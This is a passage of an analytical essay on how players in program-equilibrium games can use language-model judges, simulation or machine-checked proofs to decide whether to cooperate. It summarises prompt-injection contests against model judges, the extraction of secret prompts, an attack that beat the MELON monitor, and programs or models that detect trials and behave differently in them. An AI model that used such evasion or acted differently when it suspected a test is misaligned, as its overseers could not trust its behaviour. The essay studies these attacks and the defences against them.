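Dziemian and colleagues' contest had 464 participants and a $40,000 prize pool. Contestants could see the conversation before their text and the exact action they had to cause, which resembles attacking a public judge. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so contestants did not exhaust the models' weaknesses. One family of nearly identical texts, which presented the task as a simulation with its own controls, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

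An attack usually counted as a success only if it caused the action and concealed itself from the user. A defector in a one-shot game doesn't need concealment, because player 1 cannot take back the move. Without the concealment requirement, the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rises from 8.5% to about 16%. The contest has since become a regular event, with rounds as recent as August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

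### Secret judges

Player 1 could make rehearsal harder by hiding the judge's prompt. In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) describe an online game of the same name that tested this with thousands of secret prompts. Each player wrote a defence that told GPT-3.5 Turbo to grant access only to someone who entered a code. Attackers saw neither the defence nor the code, but they could try repeatedly and read the model's replies.

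Some players made the model reveal the code and then entered it, which would not be possible against a judge whose output stays hidden. Others overrode the defence without learning the code. To build a benchmark, Toyer and colleagues paired attacks of this second kind with defences at random, and kept 775 pairs in which the attack beat at least two of three models. These attacks did not depend on the exact wording of the defence. Players also copied attacks that had succeeded against their own accounts and used them on others, so one person's discovery soon became widely known.

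Nasr and colleagues measured the value of secrecy more directly. They studied MELON, a defence that runs an agent a second time with a different, hidden task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. Their search succeeded 76% of the time when it was given no information about MELON and 95% when it was given full details. Secrecy therefore helped, but not nearly enough to bring *q* below 0.5.

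A judge's secret instructions can also leak. A hacker published the full instructions for Claude Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's coding tool a little over two hours after the model's release, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026). They ran to 953,659 characters, about 30 times as long as the version Anthropic had published. Instructions would be harder to extract from a judge that runs once and shows its output to nobody than from a product that millions of people can question, but opponents get more chances to work them out if the judge is used in many matches.

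In a program game, hiding the judge also lets a player deviate undetected, which makes mutual defection the only stable outcome. Player 1 could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden prompt and reveal the prompt after the match. Player 2 could then confirm that the prompt had not changed, but would learn too late whether it was fair. This helps only if someone can punish player 1 afterwards for using an unfair judge.

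An organiser could instead supply a secret judge for both players. Neither player could then tamper with it, so secrecy would no longer undermine their promises, but both would have to trust the organiser. Honest authors could not test whether the judge understood their texts, so false rejections would probably rise.

### Random and late choice of judge

Player 1 can publish a list of judges and a rule for drawing one after both submissions are final, so that only the choice of judge stays hidden until then. Player 2 can check that every judge on the list is fair. A defector can practise on all of them but has to write one text without knowing which judge will read it. The draw must use a source of chance that neither player controls, because player 1 could otherwise pick the harshest judge after seeing player 2's text.

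Unlike a panel, this method needs only one reading and does not add the judges' false rejections together. If each judge has an *f* of 0.05, the draw does too, and *q* has to stay below about 0.49. Suppose there are five judges, and a defector's text fools one of them 80% of the time and each of the others with probability *t*. The overall fooling rate is

*q* = (0.8 + 4*t*)/5.

If the text works on only one judge, *q* is 0.16 and cooperation is stable. It stays stable as long as the transfer rate *t* is below about 0.41. For attacks on Opus 4.5, Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer rates from 44%, which gives a *q* of 0.51, to 81%, which gives 0.81. If judges share weaknesses to this degree, choosing one at random would not be enough on its own to keep cooperation stable, although it would fall only slightly short at the lowest measured rate.

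Drawing at random among prompts for the same model probably helps less than drawing among models. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it can still help, since an attack that always failed with one template succeeded 73.3% of the time with another. Player 1 could also vary the edits, showing some judges the comments and others only the code that runs. A defector who relies on a false comment would then fail whenever the judge drawn hadn't seen it. Adding an easily fooled judge just for variety would be a mistake, because the defector would benefit whenever that judge was drawn.

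## Judges that run the program or demand a proof

All the judges described so far reach their verdict by reading, so a defector can always look for a text that persuades them. If the submission is a program, player 1 can instead run it and respond to the move it makes, or cooperate only after a mechanical checker confirms a proof that the program will cooperate. Like an exact-match program, both methods are unaffected by persuasive wording, but they don't require the two players to submit the same text.

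### Running the opponent's program

The obvious approach is to run player 2's program with player 1's program as its input, and copy the move it returns. This works if only player 1 does it, because player 2 then gets 3 for submitting a program that cooperates and 1 for one that defects. But if both players submit copying programs, each program starts a new copy of the other in an endless loop, and no copy ever reaches a move.

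Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks this loop by adding a small chance, ε, of cooperating outright.

```
with probability epsilon:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run opponent_program on my_text and copy its move
```

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. Player 1's program has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs player 2's program, which has its own 10% chance of cooperating immediately, and so on. Eventually one copy cooperates without running anything, and each earlier copy in the chain repeats that move, so player 1 cooperates. The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or nine in this case. Oesterheld compares the program to Tit-for-Tat, which also starts by cooperating.

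A program that always defects wins cooperation only when the ε chance comes up. Its fooling rate is therefore exactly ε, whatever its comments say, and with ε = 0.1 it averages 1.4 points. A player might instead defect only some of the time. If a program defects with probability *d* each time it runs, its average payoff is

3 − (1 − 3ε)*d* − (1 − ε)*d*².

This never exceeds 3 if ε is at most 1/3. With ε = 0.4, a program that defects one time in six would score 3.02, slightly more than an honest one. Oesterheld gives a higher limit, 2/3, for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which exploiting a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5.

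Comments and appeals have no effect on a judge that runs the program, because only the code that runs affects the result. Two programs that make the same moves get the same treatment.

The method cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though defecting against them would earn 5. In *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview with Oesterheld, the host calls this sad. Oesterheld replies that it is hard to fix, and that exploiting such a program may be unwise because its author might have chosen at random between it and other programs, some of which cooperate only with opponents that treat unconditional cooperators well.

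### What simulation can sustain

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2025) worked out which outcomes programs of this kind can sustain in other games. If three players use Oesterheld's original program and each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. That is 1.8 when ε is 0.1, so the number of simulations can grow without end.

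Their improved program randomly picks how many levels of simulation to use before it starts. It gives the programs it simulates a shortened copy of its own list of random numbers, which makes them use fewer levels. Every chain of simulations therefore ends, and the program can respond to a whole imagined history of play instead of one move. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and repeating them all can make the expected running time infinite, but storing and reusing the results keeps it manageable.

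If these programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any average payoffs that coordinated play could produce, provided each player gets more than the others could limit them to. Tennenholtz proved a similar result for matching programs. Without a shared source, the programs can't sustain some cooperative outcomes, as a game with three pirates shows.

Three pirates have 30 pieces of gold and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces a split that gives everyone 9. After a defection, one pirate alone cannot afford a lawyer, so the defector's two opponents must both hire one in the same match to punish the defector. Without shared random numbers, each opponent detects the defection independently, and sometimes only one does. Pirate 1 can then average at least 10.66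 pieces by defecting three quarters of the time. Under a mild condition about when programs halt, Cooper and colleagues prove that no program can prevent this if it uses its opponents' code only by running it.

The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this problem because player 1 needs no help to punish player 2. Other two-player games may require more than one simulation. In one of the paper's examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only when the simulated player 2 returns $4, a player 2 that keeps everything a quarter of the time averages $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by always returning $4. If player 1 runs two simulations and requires player 2 to return $4 in both, that average falls to $1.69, which is less than $2.

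### Tricks that still work on a simulator

A defector can try to write a program that behaves differently in a trial run. This is impossible in Cooper and colleagues' theory, because a program's only inputs are the other programs and some random numbers, which don't reveal whether it is being simulated. Real programs may detect a trial from a clock, a network connection or a record of which function called them, and this would defeat the trial just as it would defeat a spot check. To prevent this, player 1 has to run trials in a sandbox that controls everything the program can detect, and the organiser has to run the real match in an identical sandbox.

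A defector can also exploit time limits, as Quinn's nine-second wait did in the 2013 tournament. A player whose simulation runs out of time needs a default move. If that move is cooperation, a defector can get it just by running slowly, so the default has to be defection, even though this rejects slow but honest programs.

The time limit also affects the choice of ε. With ε = 0.05, a chain between two of Oesterheld's programs averages 19 simulations, and about 7% of chains need more than 50. With ε = 0.2, the average is four and almost none need more than 50. A defector gets cooperation 20% of the time at this setting, but its average payoff is only 1.8, so a fairly large ε is better when time is short.

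Strict limits can also push players back to judging code by its text. Filan describes a later tournament, connected with the prediction-market site Manifold, that required very short JavaScript programs and disqualified slow ones. Many entries just checked whether the opponent's code contained a string meant to signal cooperation. Filan thought such checks were better than nothing for entrants who couldn't write anything cleverer, but a defector could pass one by including the string.

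**Programs that call a language model** are the hardest to test. Player 1 needs access to the same model, whose answers may vary between runs, and the model may behave differently if its input looks like a test. Model outputs during evaluations sometimes include remarks that the situation may be a test.

Suspecting a test helps a defector only if it happens more often in trials than in real matches. Suppose player 2's model cooperates when it suspects a test and defects otherwise, and player 1 makes whatever move the model made in one trial. If the model suspects a test in 90% of both trials and real matches, player 2 averages 2.89, slightly less than by always cooperating. If it suspects a test in 90% of trials but only 50% of real matches, player 2 averages 3.65. Player 1 should therefore make trials and real matches look alike, which matters more than convincing the model that a trial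 is real.

### Demanding a proof of cooperation

A player can also require a proof before it cooperates. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell (2022) analyse a program called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation".

```
if proof_search(k, opponent_text, "opponent cooperates with me"):
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The search passes every string of up to *k* characters to a *proof checker*, an ordinary program that tests whether each step of a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule.

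A checker is *sound* if it accepts only proofs of true statements. DUPOC cooperates only if a sound checker has accepted a proof that the opponent cooperates, so it never cooperates with a defector, and its fooling rate is zero. Compliments, commands and false comments cannot make the checker accept a false proof, because they are not valid proof steps. Tangled code does not help a defector either, because it makes proofs longer, and DUPOC defects if no proof fits within *k* characters.

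This protection depends on defecting by default. CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. If its proofs are limited to ten characters, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. A defector facing a much higher limit could try to get the same result with code that is hard to analyse.

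### Why two copies cooperate

When DUPOC plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if *k* is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This condition looks circular, and when Critch, Dennis and Russell asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% predicted that the proof search would fail and the program would defect.

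The explanation is *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic from 1955. It holds that if a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both copies cooperate", and the argument has four steps:

1. If a short enough proof of the statement exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true.
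2. Step 1 follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both copies cooperate.
4. Critch's version of the theorem keeps track of length and shows that, for a large enough *k*, this proof fits within the limit. Both searches find it, and both copies cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids an infinite chain of proofs about proofs by using a sentence that refers to itself. For two copies of DUPOC, that sentence is roughly "if the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate".

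The same reasoning shows that two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, because a proof that both defect would make both defect. Two programs that cooperate unless they find a proof of defection therefore do worse than two that defect unless they find a proof of cooperation.

DUPOC can cooperate with an opponent whose code differs from its own, because extra spaces or a different layout don't affect a proof about what a program does. Oesterheld proves that DUPOC also cooperates with the simulation program described earlier. That program either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC's move, so its code directly implies that it cooperates if DUPOC does. By Löb's theorem, DUPOC can then prove that the program cooperates, and so DUPOC cooperates too. One player can therefore simulate while the other demands a proof, and they don't need to agree on a method beforehand.

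A proof search will miss some honest opponents, but honesty is still the better choice unless the search always fails. If one of two DUPOC-like programs fails to find a proof and defects, the other cannot prove that the first cooperates, because that would be false, so it defects too. If this happens in a share *f* of matches, each honest player averages 3 − 2*f*, while a defector gets 1. At *f* = 0.8, for example, honest players average 1.4.

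### A machine-checked theory

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong by hand, so Duclaux and colleagues rebuilt the theory in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in which a small program, the *kernel*, checks every proof. The code contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months. Readers have to trust the kernel, an existing library of mathematical logic, and ten new definitions, but not the agents.

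The project settled what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD, which Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. They conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD, so the two programs should make opposite moves, and since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it should be the one that defects. But this argument was not a proof, because their proof checker did not necessarily treat the two moves alike. Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system in which swapping the moves turns every valid proof into another of the same length. In that system the conjecture is true for every *k*, so CUPOD gets 0 and DUPOC gets 5.

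Duclaux and colleagues also found that cooperation rises with transparency. When the eight programs could identify one another exactly, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. DUPOC was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium. When transparency fell below the sharp thresholds described earlier, cooperation collapsed, except in narrow ranges where populations cycled between strategies.

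Removing comments from the source a judge reads should do little harm, but hiding a prompt or part of the code removes information about how the program behaves, and may leave honest players too uncertain to cooperate. This risk is greater for more cautious programs, which need more information before they cooperate.

### A model proposes and a checker decides

Trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A language model can search far more efficiently, and player 1 can use one without trusting its judgement:

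1. Player 1 fixes the statement to prove before seeing player 2's text.
2. The model reads player 2's program and writes a candidate proof.
3. The checker tests the proof.
4. Player 1 cooperates if the proof passes, and defects if none passes in the time allowed.

The model can safely read the comments. If a false comment misleads the model into writing an invalid proof, the checker rejects it. An embedded instruction to "accept" has no effect, because the checker decides whether to accept. Manipulation can still cause a false rejection, but player 2 gains nothing from being rejected. An honest author would want to add comments that help the model find a proof, and a defector would gain nothing by copying them.

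The argument that two copies cooperate assumes that each will find a proof if one exists within the limit, but a model may miss one. Critch, Dennis and Russell point out that the order of the search doesn't matter, so a program can try the model's suggestions first and keep the exhaustive search as a fallback. If the first suggestion is the right proof, two copies finish in a fraction of a second. A practical program would also need a time limit, and its author would have to show that the argument still holds when that limit cuts the fallback short.

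### Proving the wrong statement

The checker guarantees that the statement is true, but not that it is the statement player 1 needed. A defector's best hope is therefore to get player 1 to prove a statement that seems to establish cooperation but doesn't.

Suppose player 1 asks for a proof that "if player 2's program finishes, it cooperates". A program that loops forever satisfies this because it never finishes. If the rules count an unfinished program as defecting, player 1 has a valid proof but still gets 0. A proof that player 2 cooperates with unconditional cooperators is no better, as Quinn's 2013 program showed. The proved statement also has to refer to the code that will run in the match, not to a harmless function with a similar name.

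If the model chooses the statement to prove after reading player 2's text, comments and appeals in that text can again manipulate the judge by influencing its choice. Player 1 should instead use a fixed template stating that player 2's program, given player 1's program as input, finishes and returns "cooperate". The definitions of these terms also need to be checked. If Duclaux and colleagues had defined a program's move incorrectly, the kernel would still have accepted theorems that followed from that definition.

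Even experts can misjudge what a logical condition does. Critch, Dennis and Russell describe a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". This sounds like self-defence, and they set readers the easy exercise of showing that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough limit, DIMCID defects against everyone. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of its condition, which is an "if" statement whose first half is "I cooperate". Defecting makes that first half false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. A proof of the condition would therefore make the condition true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. A language-model judge could easily read DIMCID as a cautious cooperator, but a checker that demanded a proof of its cooperation would never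 get one.

### Is proof search practical?

Oesterheld argued for simulation partly on the grounds that searching for proofs takes too long. In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell could only conjecture that two copies of DUPOC with a smarter search would finish on an ordinary computer. By November 2026, AI agents had written thousands of machine-checked proofs for Duclaux and colleagues, including proofs about how these programs behave. That objection to proof search is therefore much weaker for short programs written in a formal language.

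It still has some force in a real match. Duclaux and colleagues proved what their programs' searches would find without running the searches, which they describe as computationally impractical. The project took about two months, whereas the 2013 tournament allowed ten seconds per match. The project's programs also used a purpose-built language with only ten basic constructions. Proving the same things about an ordinary Python program would first require a formal account of the parts of Python it uses.

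Some honest programs may be impossible for any proof search to verify. One program in the study cooperates with every opponent except CUPOD. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD and cooperates if it finds none. To cooperate in return, DUPOC would have to prove that this search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within DUPOC's own limit. Better AI might not remove this false rejection.

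Proof therefore suits players who have hours rather than seconds and accept a restricted policy language, like the one suggested earlier. Simulation is easier to use for ordinary code and short time limits.

### Policies with no formal meaning

A faster search or a better checker doesn't help when a language model carries out a policy written in plain English. "Cooperate with reasonable opponents" has no formal meaning, so there is no exact statement about it to prove. Cooper and colleagues also note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

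Programs that act randomly can still cooperate on the basis of proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability *q* once it proves that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. With *q* = 0.9, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time. But that proof uses the program's explicit instructions about chance, and a written policy has none. The model's calculation is exact in principle, and running it with fixed random numbers proves what it does on that occasion, but this is just a simulation and reveals little about other occasions.

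Player 1 can therefore only sample the policy's behaviour, by giving player 2's model the policy and player 1's text and recording its move. If the trial matches the real conditions, a single sample is a useful deterrent. A policy that defects at random 20% of the time averages 2.76 against a player who copies the result of one trial, less than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. More samples would detect the defection more often but would not help against a model that recognises trials.
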